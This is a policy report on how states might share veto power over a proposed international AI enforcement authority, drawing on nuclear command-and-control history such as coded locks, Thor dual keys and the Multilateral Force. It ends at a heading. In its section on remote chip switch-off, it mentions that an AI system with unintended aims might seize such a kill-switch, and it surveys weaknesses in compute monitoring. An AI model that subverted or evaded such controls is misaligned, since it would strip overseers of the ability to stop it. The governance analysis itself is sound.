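# The Always/Never Dilemma in Member-State Control over International AI Enforcement

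## What an international AI authority would enforce and how states could hold it in check

An international AI authority is a proposed body that would enforce limits on AI development against states and companies. No such body exists, but researchers and, more recently, some governments have worked on parts of the design: which limits it would enforce, how it would detect violations, how it could respond, and whose consent it would need before acting. Consent matters because a body able to switch off a country's AI chips could do great harm by mistake or if the wrong people controlled it. States would be unlikely to create one without some way to stop it.

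The case for international limits on AI starts with harms that spread beyond the country where a model is trained. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in November 2026 that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, read the warning to a parliamentary committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government can restrain its own companies, but doing so alone puts it at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating although both would prefer that neither did. It argues that a deal becomes possible once each state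 can check what the others are doing.

Many proposals express the limit as a compute threshold. The arithmetic operations used to train a model can be counted, and an agreement would set a number above which a developer needs permission or may not train at all.

### Chips as the lever

Those operations run on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why regulators should start with these chips. Large clusters draw so much power that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas algorithms and datasets are easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Finally, very few firms make them.

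The supply chain for AI chips is extremely concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which surveys eight proposed agreements, points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear trade. Each sensitive item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that restrict nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The firms that make AI chips and their inputs answer to a handful of governments. Any of those governments could hold up much of the enforcement by declining to make its own companies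 cooperate, whatever the treaty's voting rule.

Control over chips may become less effective over time. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a given capability requires, and smaller clusters are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before any other part of the system. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but millions remain unaccounted for or only roughly located. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Harack and colleagues assume that both will happen and still think that,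 given time, states could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing.

### From inspection to attack

Inspection is the mildest of the proposed means of enforcement. It penalises nobody, but every harsher step depends on its findings. Seven of the eight agreements in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would put inspectors on site, and several also call for tamper-proof cameras or for rerunning a developer's declared computations to see whether the results match. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

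The next measure is refusing chip licences. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and a companion treaty would bar states without a certificate from importing advanced chips. Refusing licences works slowly because the chips already in the country keep running, and it has the least effect on a state that makes its own.

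Remote switch-off is faster. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, each chip carries a digital licence that a regulator has to renew periodically, and the chip stops or slows down if the licence lapses. Four of the eight agreements include some kind of kill-switch. Sastry and colleagues call this approach highly speculative and warn that attackers, or an AI system with unintended aims, might take control of the switch and use it against the computing infrastructure it was meant to regulate. A cruder method, which needs no special chips, is to keep all the chips in monitored buildings where someone can cut the power to a building from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort, but it requires someone at the breaker who will obey the authority over the host government's objections.

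Sanctions are the obvious recourse against a defector (a state that breaks the agreement, openly or in secret) whose chips cannot be shut off remotely. The other members would cut off its trade, its banks or its access to foreign cloud computing, each at some expense to itself. A more forceful option is sabotage or an air strike on a data centre that a government refuses to open to inspectors or shut down. Sastry and colleagues recommend research on controls built into chips partly because these could reduce the need for physical enforcement or the threat of it.

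Enforcement measures differ in how much harm a mistake would do. An authority that wrongly refuses a licence can grant it a month later, but it cannot undo an air strike, which could start a war if the target is a nuclear-armed state. States would therefore probably demand wider consent for violent measures than for mild ones, although an authority would need the violent ones against its most determined opponents.

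### What it means to hold a key

A state is a key-holder if its consent counts towards authorising an action. Consent may be an ordinary vote, which officials then carry out, or a cryptographic signature, which a machine checks. To sign orders, each government uses a private key, a long number that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can use it to confirm that a signature is genuine, but not to forge one. The machine that issues chip licences, or the chip itself, carries out an order only after receiving enough valid signatures on the same text.

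Under a k-of-n rule, an action needs the consent of at least k of the n key-holders, where k is a design choice. If states A, B and C use a 2-of-3 rule, A and B can order licences withheld from a company even if C refuses, but the order fails if B refuses too. The blocking minority, the smallest group that can stop an action by withholding consent, is therefore two states in this case and n − k + 1 in general. If the rule requires all three signatures, the blocking minority is one, so every member has a single-state veto.

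| Key-holders (n) | Signatures needed (k) | Blocking minority (n − k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

If a fourth state joins, a 2-of-4 rule would let A and B order a shutdown while C and D, with equal authority, order the chips back on. A 3-of-4 rule prevents this because any two groups of three share at least two members, who would have to sign both orders.

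Under the same signature rule, a party's refusal to sign can make enforcement stricter or more lenient, depending on what the signatures authorize. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which chips begin a large training run only when all the parties have signed it, and they compare it to the coded locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one person to open. A party that withholds its signature under this scheme stops the training run. If the signatures instead authorize a penalty, a party that withholds its signature protects the accused.

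Key-holders also need to know what they are signing, but the details of a training run may be a trade secret or a military secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a developer prove a statement about its training run without revealing anything else. They write that a veto makes it harder for any one actor to do something reckless but also gives each holder great power, and they cite cases in which well-meant vetoes delayed the aims they were supposed to serve.

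### Three powers called a veto

A state that asks for a veto over the authority could be asking for any of three things.

A member state may want to block a new rule. Suppose algorithms have improved and most members want to lower the compute threshold. If one member withholds its consent, the authority goes on enforcing its existing rules, including the old threshold. The harm builds up slowly, as developers can train more capable models below that threshold each year.

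The state may instead want to block a single act of enforcement. Suppose inspectors report an undeclared data centre and the authority proposes to stop the owner's licences. If the state refuses to sign, the owner escapes the penalty. The authority keeps its powers for the next case, but other governments will have seen that a refusal can block enforcement.

The most drastic power is to disable the authority itself. Key-holders might cancel its signing keys, so that chips reject its orders, or end its legal mandate. All enforcement would then stop, including against any defector whose case was pending. Members could reasonably want this power because intruders might steal the authority's keys, a faction might take over its staff, or the authority might begin to act outside its mandate. In any of these cases, a member that could only vote on individual acts would have little protection. The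 shutdown rule sets how many key-holders are needed to disable the authority.

A treaty can require a different number of signatures for each kind of decision. Four states might require all four signatures to change a rule, three to refuse a licence and two to shut the authority down. Saying that a state "has a veto" is therefore not enough without specifying which decisions it can block.

### The position in December 2026

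Governments have so far made domestic or voluntary international commitments, and none of the international proposals of autumn 2026 includes an enforcer. The closest is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president on 21 September. It asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds, which is the strongest response it mentions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day, but the United States and China had not.

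By contrast, a White House official said that the United States would press members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The United States preferred to talk with China. In September the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

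Nine governments and nine companies went into more detail on 9 November in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. The developers among them promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training, so each company would control its own shutdowns. Two further proposals are for 2027. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by then, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), and Burnham wants a G20 compact that provides for independent verification.

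The United States alone controls the closest thing to a switch that has actually been used. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. That would support enforcement across borders, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, which may be enough to explain the reversal.

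The introduction to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), a discussion by a former legal adviser to the State Department, calls the June order "unprecedented". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what has developed since as a de facto licensing system for AI models. By mid-October the administration had not published its framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. No foreign state had the power to stop or prolong the June order.

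Some doubt that anything stronger will follow. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national interests and slow diplomacy make preventive agreements nearly impossible, and expects narrow deals struck in a crisis instead. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

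If states create an international AI authority, they will have to decide how easily they can stop it. Designers of nuclear command systems faced a similar choice, known as the always/never dilemma, between weapons that might fail to fire on a proper order and weapons that might fire without one. Those designers had to satisfy only one government, whereas an AI authority would have to satisfy many, and one of the states with a veto may be the state it needs to act against. A veto strong enough to disable the authority might therefore leave it too weak to act against a state that breaks the rules.

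## The always/never dilemma in nuclear command

A government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack needs its enemies to believe that the weapons would work even after a surprise strike. It also needs confidence that nobody will set one off by accident or without permission. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the conflict between these needs in a 1992 book, *Guarding the Guardians*, and a winter 1992/93 article, *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019) quotes the article's definition, in which leaders want high assurance that the weapons will "always work when directed" and similar assurance that they will "never be used in the absence of authorized direction".

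An always failure occurs when a justified and properly ordered action does not happen. Even the suspicion that one is likely can be dangerous. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) told a US Senate committee that rivals who think a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable have a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. A never failure is an action that nobody properly ordered or that the facts did not justify. A single never failure with nuclear weapons could start an escalation that threatens civilisation.

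Arceneaux, following Feaver's article, divides the problem into reliability, safety and security. The main threat to reliability is decapitation, a first strike that destroys the weapons or cuts the leaders off from them. Safety means preventing accidents. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana, where they sat unprotected on a runway for about ten hours before anyone noticed. Security means preventing unauthorised use by an officer who defies national policy, or by a unit about to be overrun that would rather fire its weapons than lose them.

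The always and never requirements conflict because many safeguards add a step before firing. A crew may have to receive a code, get a second officer's agreement or assemble the weapon, and an enemy attack could prevent any of these. Removing the step makes retaliation more certain, but it also removes an obstacle for a rogue or confused officer.

Designers therefore have to decide what should happen if a crew hears nothing. When communication breaks down, the weapons in a fail-safe system stay unused, while crews in a fail-deadly system can still fire. Feaver also warns of systems that "fail impotent". Arceneaux distinguishes this from failing safe because, although the weapons stay unused in both cases, a system fails impotent when its government meant to fire and could not.

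### Civilian control and the person at the top

In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand, turning the dilemma into a trilemma. Political leaders wanted much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones. Civilian control is a separate demand because disciplined generals could run a reliable and safe arsenal while leaving elected leaders out of the decision.

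In the United States, the demand rested partly on an assumption that generals would be more willing than politicians to use the bomb. Wellerstein thinks this was probably correct at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more aggressive military advice (*NC3 Decision Making*, 2019).

Civilian control does not protect against a bad decision by the civilian in charge. Under US Air Force doctrine, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and former defence secretary William Perry has confirmed that a determined president could bypass the secretary. Feaver's "never" covers accidental and unauthorised use, so it excludes an authentic but unjustified order. Codes and locks would not stop such an order. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) called for major changes to constrain a president who tried to use nuclear weapons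 first without apparent cause.

One possible change is to require two civilians to consent to a launch. An enemy might then hope to disable the arsenal by killing either of them. Wellerstein suggests the rule could revert to a single decision-maker under conditions the government sets in advance. That would restore the ability to retaliate, but it would also give anyone who wanted to act alone a reason to remove the other person.

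### Two distinctions that are easy to confuse

Positive control covers measures meant to make sure that crews carry out an order, and negative control covers those meant to make sure that nothing happens without one.

Assertive and delegative control differ in who is able to use the weapons. Under assertive control, the centre keeps that physical ability until it gives the order, so the weapons stay inert if no order comes. Under delegative control, people lower in the chain of command already have the ability and can use the weapons even if they hear nothing from the centre. Assertive systems emphasise negative control and delegative systems emphasise positive control, but each needs some of both.

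| | Assertive system | Delegative system |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control | Communication links that can still carry codes after an attack | Orders and codes that commanders already hold |
| Negative control | Locks that only the centre can open | Rules that require several officers to act together |

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, classes systems that prefer negative control as assertive and systems that prefer positive control as delegative. His examples show why the two pairs of terms are still not interchangeable. During the Cold War the United States let many crews hold usable weapons in peacetime because it trusted its negative controls and its personnel. China keeps the ability to fire centralised for as long as possible, so it needs very good positive control to get orders out after an attack.

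Official usage adds to the confusion over "positive control." The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* uses the phrase "safe, secure, and under positive control" to cover the whole problem, including the prevention of unwanted detonations. Testers can measure positive control in the narrower sense. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which examines a US testing instruction, the military estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and take every step needed to commit a weapon. Arceneaux avoids the terms "positive control" and "negative control" because writers use them so inconsistently.

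### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that interrupts the arming sequence until someone enters the correct code. Modern versions allow only a few attempts, and some destroy critical parts of the weapon if someone tampers with the lock or repeatedly enters the wrong code. A related device, the permissive enable system, blocks the launch of a missile rather than the arming of its warhead. With either device, a soldier can have custody of a weapon without being able to use it.

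The United States developed these locks after placing nuclear weapons at its allies' bases in Europe. The National Security Archive reports that officials wanted to guard against an ally seizing a weapon or a "psychotic attempt" to fire one. President Kennedy halted further deployments until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the government to buying them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The order covered weapons for American as well as allied forces, so the concern extended to the country's own troops.

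The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough given the need to have them ready. Engineers had first called the device a "prescribed action link" but changed the name to "permissive action link" in the hope that it would sound less restrictive to the military. Wellerstein notes that commanders also resisted such measures because an enemy might conclude that a more complicated system was less likely to respond.

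The officers' concern was reasonable, because a crew that cannot get the code cannot use a locked weapon. How much a lock reduces readiness depends on when the centre releases the code. Releasing it early leaves little protection against unauthorised use by commanders, but if the centre waits until the last moment, an attack may stop the code from arriving. Narang writes that the designers of locks have always expected them to delay unauthorised use, not to rule it out.

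### Launch votes in the Minuteman squadrons

The American Minuteman missiles, based in underground silos, raised the same problem on a larger scale. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on fitting them with permissive action links until a feasibility report was ready. The missile force also came to rely on a form of voting among its crews. Public descriptions of this scheme agree in outline, but the length of the delay it uses is harder to establish.

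A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch control centres, each with a crew of two officers who must turn their keys together to cast one launch vote. Votes from two centres launch the missiles immediately. A vote from only one centre starts a timer, and another centre can stop the launch by sending an inhibit command before the timer runs out. If none does, the missiles launch.

If a launch always needed two of the five centres, an attack that destroyed four of them would leave the last crew unable to launch. If it needed only one, a single rogue crew could start a nuclear war. The timer lets one centre launch alone, but only after a delay in which no other centre objects. A lone surviving crew can therefore still launch, while a rogue crew has to wait, which gives any other crews that are alive and connected a chance to object.

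The scheme can fail on both the "never" and the "always" side. A centre with a cut cable is as silent as one that has been destroyed, so a rogue crew could launch by isolating the others. Two crews acting together could launch without delay, so voting cannot replace locks and codes. A lone surviving crew can launch only if its missiles survive until the timer runs out.

### Permission in advance

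Pre-delegation prepares for broken communications by giving commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in advance. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorised instructions that let the armed forces use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a stand-in. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and later asked the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to make sure all the commanders involved understood them the same way. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

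The main argument for pre-delegation is that an enemy cannot intercept an order that the commander already has. Feaver and Geers also find it better than the alternatives. A nuclear attack might kill or cut off several officials in the presidential line of succession, and the survivors would probably know little about the war plans. Passing command down through the military would be quicker but legally doubtful, and if communications failed and recovered, several people might believe they were in charge. Under pre-delegation, the president sets the conditions and can take back control once communications return. It also costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network able to survive every conceivable attack would be prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build one at all.

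The argument against it rests on the same independence. A commander who is supposed to act when all contact is lost must already have every code a launch requires, so a coded lock would not stop them. They would also be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain, which leaves their integrity as the only safeguard.

Even loyal officers may judge a situation differently from the president. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if Soviet planes were massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. A president might have wanted to wait. Detailed instructions could limit officers' discretion but would work badly in a crisis that nobody had foreseen. Publicising the arrangement strengthens deterrence but also helps an enemy look for ways around it.

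Feaver and Geers think the case is stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-armed missiles for shooting down bombers. These have to be fired within minutes, and a mistaken shot would explode mainly over the United States and Canada instead of on enemy soil. Papers released to the National Security Archive show that presidents similarly accepted almost automatic use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances.

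Some of the instructions nevertheless went much further. By 1968 a plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers proposed letting commanders respond against just one of the two countries and having them answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. According to the record published by the National Security Archive, national security adviser Walt Rostow called the old arrangement "dangerous", and the Joint Chiefs all agreed to the change. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some pre-delegated authority in 1976. It is not publicly known whether any remains.

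### The question of timing

Narang argues that the choice between assertive and delegative control is too static. Soldiers have to fire the weapons, so every state that intends to be able to use them must give soldiers the ability to do so at some point. He therefore asks whether a state does this in peacetime, early in a conflict, in the middle or near the end. The ability to fire matters more here than the legal authority, since a crew with a usable weapon could fire it without permission.

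Pakistan is an example of an early handover. Its main rival, India, has stronger conventional forces, and Pakistan threatens to use short-range nuclear weapons against an invading army. In peacetime it appears to keep warheads and missiles apart in central storage, which protects them from theft and unauthorised use. If India mobilised, Pakistan would probably join the warheads to the missiles and prepare to move them towards the front. After that, the weapons might have few physical controls.

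Waiting longer would be risky because India might cut Pakistan's communications, as a retired commander of India's nuclear forces has suggested it would try to do. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that at least the battlefield weapons must therefore fail deadly. Any nuclear-armed submarines would pose a similar problem, since they would have to leave port before Indian forces could trap or sink them, and their crews would probably take the ability to fire with them.

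China seems to do the opposite. It plans to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating and appears to delay the handover until as late as possible. This greatly reduces the danger that a unit will fire without permission, but China has to trust that its leaders could still assemble the weapons and send orders after being hit, which no exercise can fully test. Narang's account of both countries relies on open sources about secretive systems, and he presents much of it as hypothesis.

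Arceneaux uses this idea to sort states into three types. Delegative states hand over the ability to fire in peacetime, and assertive states do so late in a crisis. States with conditional control fall in between, keeping tight control in peacetime and giving it up early in a crisis. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, puts Russia and North Korea in this group. The examples below also draw on Narang's account of when states delegate.

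| Type | Crews gain the ability to fire | Main danger | Likely examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Accidental or unauthorised use | British missile submarines |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Unintended escalation | Pakistan, Russia, North Korea |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Decapitation | China |

Arceneaux considers conditional control a distinct source of danger, even though it looks like a compromise. A rival that sees warheads leaving storage may mistake a precaution for the start of an attack. The armed forces also gain influence over nuclear decisions just as political leaders are trying to calm the situation, and everyone has poor information. Russia, for example, would probably move warheads from central storage to its missile and bomber bases early in a crisis and remove their coded locks. Arceneaux concludes that a conflict could turn nuclear even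 if neither side had crossed the other's declared red lines. Assertive control carries the least risk of this kind, but a state that adopts it must accept that it might be unable to retaliate.

In Arceneaux's theory, three conditions explain a state's choice. The first is a nearby enemy that has much stronger conventional forces and whose army could cross the terrain between them. Such an enemy makes reliability urgent and pushes the state to delegate earlier. The second is domestic threats to the regime, which discourage early delegation because leaders fear that rivals could get hold of the weapons. The third is a highly autonomous military, which tends to want custody of the weapons and freedom to decide how to use them.

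Arceneaux tested the theory on India, Pakistan and apartheid South Africa, using archives and interviews with officials. South Africa fits the pattern well. It faced no overwhelming neighbour, its regime was in trouble at home, and according to Narang it kept its few bombs in pieces that political, military and scientific representatives had to assemble. Pakistan is harder to interpret because it has a stronger neighbour, domestic unrest and a powerful army all at once. Three countries are also too few to show how much each condition matters.

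### Reducing both failures at a price

Coded locks, separate storage and pre-delegation each reduce one kind of failure but make the other more likely. Robust communications can reduce both. If leaders are confident that an order will get through after an attack, they can keep the codes for longer without making retaliation less certain, and have less need to authorise commanders in advance. The United States has several overlapping links, including aircraft from which officers can pass on launch orders if ground centres are destroyed.

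More time has a similar effect. Feaver recommends spending heavily on anything that gives a president longer to check a warning and consult advisers, such as better communications or missile defences, provided that the weapons remain usable. Weapons that can survive a first strike also give a president more time. Wellerstein reports that Blair and Perry want the United States to be confident enough in its surviving forces that it would not have to retaliate while an attack is still under way.

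Some safety devices avoid most of the trade-off because they do not depend on a message from anyone. Sensors in American warheads prevent detonation unless the weapon has gone through the exact sequence of spin, acceleration and altitude change of a real strike. They protect against a dropped or burning bomb without making a crew wait for a code, but not against an officer who launches the weapon in the normal way.

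Few countries can spend as much on these improvements as the United States has. Narang mentions rumours that North Korea once commanded its nuclear forces over its mobile phone network, which an enemy could jam at the start of a crisis. A government in that position may have to choose between weapons that its own officers could misuse and weapons that an order might never reach.

Spending more money does not remove the human part of the problem either. Feaver told the Senate that reviews of the American system had found faulty rules and habits more often than faulty equipment. Superiors who restrict a unit so tightly that it cannot do its job give it an incentive to invent workarounds. They may not know about these workarounds, so they may overestimate their control.

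## Nuclear weapons that needed more than one state's consent

The always/never dilemma usually assumes that one government decides and a chain of officers carries out the decision. During the Cold War, the United States and its European allies also built or planned nuclear forces that could be fired only if several governments agreed. In such a force, one government's refusal could cause an always failure even if all the equipment worked and every officer followed orders.

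### Two keys for one missile

From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated up to 60 American Thor missiles from bases in England. Each carried a 1.44-megaton warhead and could reach the Soviet Union. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains how the two countries shared control. An agreement of February 1958 made any launch a joint decision. Orders travelled down separate British and American chains of command to the same launch site, where an officer from each country had a key. The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead, so the missile could not launch without British consent, and without American consent it could at most have carried an unarmed warhead to its target.

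Britain wanted a key partly because the Labour opposition was attacking the government over American nuclear operations on British soil. Ministers asked for a clause that would "at least appear to give" Britain some physical control.

A launch took 15 minutes. Crews checked the equipment, raised the missile, fuelled it and switched it to internal power. According to one launch officer, they turned the keys only in the last phase, after receiving authenticated codes. They could also pause the countdown eight or two minutes before launch, so the two governments could have started preparations before agreeing to fire.

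Those 15 minutes were enough only if the warhead was already on the missile. The original plan was to keep the warheads in storage until a crisis, and Thor would then have needed 24 to 57 hours to get ready. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 officials decided to fit the warheads permanently. American control then depended on little more than the second key. An adviser warned the US secretary of state that if holding one firing key amounted to "exclusive custody" of the warhead, Britain could claim the same because it held the other key.

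In practice the British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in each launch, and Thor never had permissive action links. Twigge and Scott think that British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles without American consent, but find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden a British refusal. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault, but another officer recalled that devising ways around the two keys was "a game we all played".

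The keys also controlled only firing. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's bomber force had 59 of the 60 Thors ready to launch within 15 minutes, apparently without consulting the Americans. Britain had no veto over what the United States did with the rest of its arsenal. President Kennedy promised to telephone Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, before doing anything drastic about Cuba, but the top official at the Foreign Office warned that the promise did not mean Washington would consult Britain.

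### A fleet with many owners

The Multilateral Force (MLF) would have extended shared control to any NATO member that wanted to join and pay. *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004) traces it to December 1960, when the United States offered NATO five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles if the Europeans could devise a way to manage them. By 1963 the American plan had changed to 25 surface ships carrying 200 missiles, with crews from several countries.

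American officials put the cost of each missile ready to fire in peacetime at $13.7 million on a ship and $25 million on a submarine, according to a memo by the Italian general Rossi (1963), *Note by SMD on NATO MLF*. The Italians doubted that the ships would survive. They asked what would happen if the Soviet Union sent a cheap armed vessel to follow each one, and the American delegation had no answer.

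Field Marshal Montgomery called mixed crews "utter and complete poppycock" in the House of Lords, as Time reported. The United States tried them anyway on the *Biddle*, a warship that drew half its crew from six allied countries. Kustnetsov reports that the crew worked well together, but the trial could not show whether their governments would have agreed on a launch.

The force had a mainly political purpose, since the United States would still have held 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons. Soviet missiles could by then reach American cities, and Europeans wondered whether the United States would still risk a nuclear war to defend Europe. American officials worried that West Germany might follow Britain and France in building a bomb. A survey by State Department analysts, now published by the Wilson Center, found that West Germany was the only non-nuclear ally it covered that was "restive"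 about having no share in nuclear weapons.

### Rival voting rules

Kennedy was willing to share the ships but not the final decision. At a White House meeting in February 1963, he saw no justification for giving up the American veto, but doubted that Europeans would find the force attractive if the United States kept it (US State Department, Office of the Historian, *174. Memorandum of Conversation*). Livingston Merchant, the ambassador about to present the plan in Europe, suggested requiring unanimity, so that every participating country would have a veto and the United States would have no special right.

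Gerard Smith, a State Department official who worked on the plan, thought unanimity was good for the Europeans as well. Smith (1963), in *Dictabelt from Mr. Smith*, argued that the United States would come under pressure to leave Europe altogether if it had no veto. He proposed requiring unanimity to fire the weapons but a lower threshold for decisions about production, deployment and targeting. Members could reconsider the firing rule once they had some experience.

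The West German government wanted a timetable for that change. In April 1963 Chancellor Adenauer proposed requiring unanimity for a transitional period of some years, then majority decisions. In his letter, in the Office of the Historian's *187. Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* (1963), he conceded that firing against American wishes would be "problematic", because the force would probably need help from the main American arsenal. But he also needed the public to see the MLF as genuine participation. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*, his defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, spoke openly of persuading the Americans to drop any special veto once the force existed. West Germany expected to pay 40 per cent of the costs.

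The Italian defence staff reached a similar position on military grounds. Rossi thought majority rule was obviously better for a weapon that had to work, but he would accept unanimity rather than have no force at all.

The British government disliked the project because it thought the fleet was expensive and feared that giving West Germany some nuclear status would make it want more. In 1964 it proposed the Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, to be made up mainly of British bombers and British and American submarines. The Wilson Center's *Atlantic Nuclear Force Her Majesty's Government Proposal* (1964) gives the force's voting rule, which also covered any change to the control system.

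| Rule for firing | Who could stop a launch | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any participant | United States |
| Unanimity for some years, then a majority | Any participant at first, later only a large enough group | West Germany |
| Vetoes for the nuclear powers, and for others on request | The United States, Britain, France if it joined, and any country in the mixed-crew part that wanted a veto | Britain |

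France rejected shared control in principle. In January 1963, President de Gaulle turned down the Multilateral Force (MLF) and instead offered West Germany a part in France's own nuclear force.

### Would an enemy have believed it?

Every additional veto gives an enemy another reason to doubt that the weapons would be fired. Kennedy raised the problem at a news conference on 14 February 1963, reported in Papers Past's *Nuclear Arms in Europe*. He said the weapons might have to be fired within five minutes, which left no time to poll 15 nations. Somebody would have to decide for Europe, and the allies had not agreed who.

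Governments can save time by consenting in advance. Britain did something like this with its own weapons in later decades. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the prime minister decided whether to allocate them to NATO, and NATO commanders could then receive some authority over the use of tactical weapons. Unwillingness is harder to fix than delay, because a faster procedure doesn't help if one government would rather stay out of a war. An enemy could also concentrate its threats on whichever participant seemed most hesitant.

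The British proposal only partly acknowledged the danger. It warned that the force would be less credible if NATO members outside it could veto its use, so it let the owners instruct the commander without them. But it offered every owner a veto. Although the owners would have chosen to join and share the costs, a refusal from any one of them would have stopped a launch as effectively as a refusal from an outside member.

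President Eisenhower discussed pre-delegation for air defence weapons, whose use could threaten the territory of America's allies, at a secret meeting in June 1958. According to notes quoted by Feaver and Geers, he stressed "the weakness of coalitions" and recalled that this weakness was largely the secret of Napoleon's success. He also cited Clausewitz's view that war is a political act, so civil authorities would seek control. Together, the two remarks describe the allies' problem, which is that coalitions fight badly because each government wants a say, but a government whose territory is at risk will insist on having one.

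Supporters of the MLF could reply that it was mainly meant to reassure allies. A Dutch foreign ministry paper, described in the Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, listed six advantages of the force, all of them political. Walt Rostow told Kennedy that the Germans did not trust the British, French or Italians and mainly wanted to tie the United States to Germany. He thought control was not yet urgent for Bonn, which wanted "first-class citizenship" in the alliance. Smith thought joint ownership would also strengthen America's moral duty to retaliate if another member were attacked.

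The reply is persuasive for the MLF, but only because the United States had thousands of other warheads it could fire alone. If the committee had deadlocked, the Soviet Union would still have faced almost all of NATO's nuclear weapons. The same fact supports the Dutch defence minister's complaint that the force was "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable".

### Why the allies dropped it

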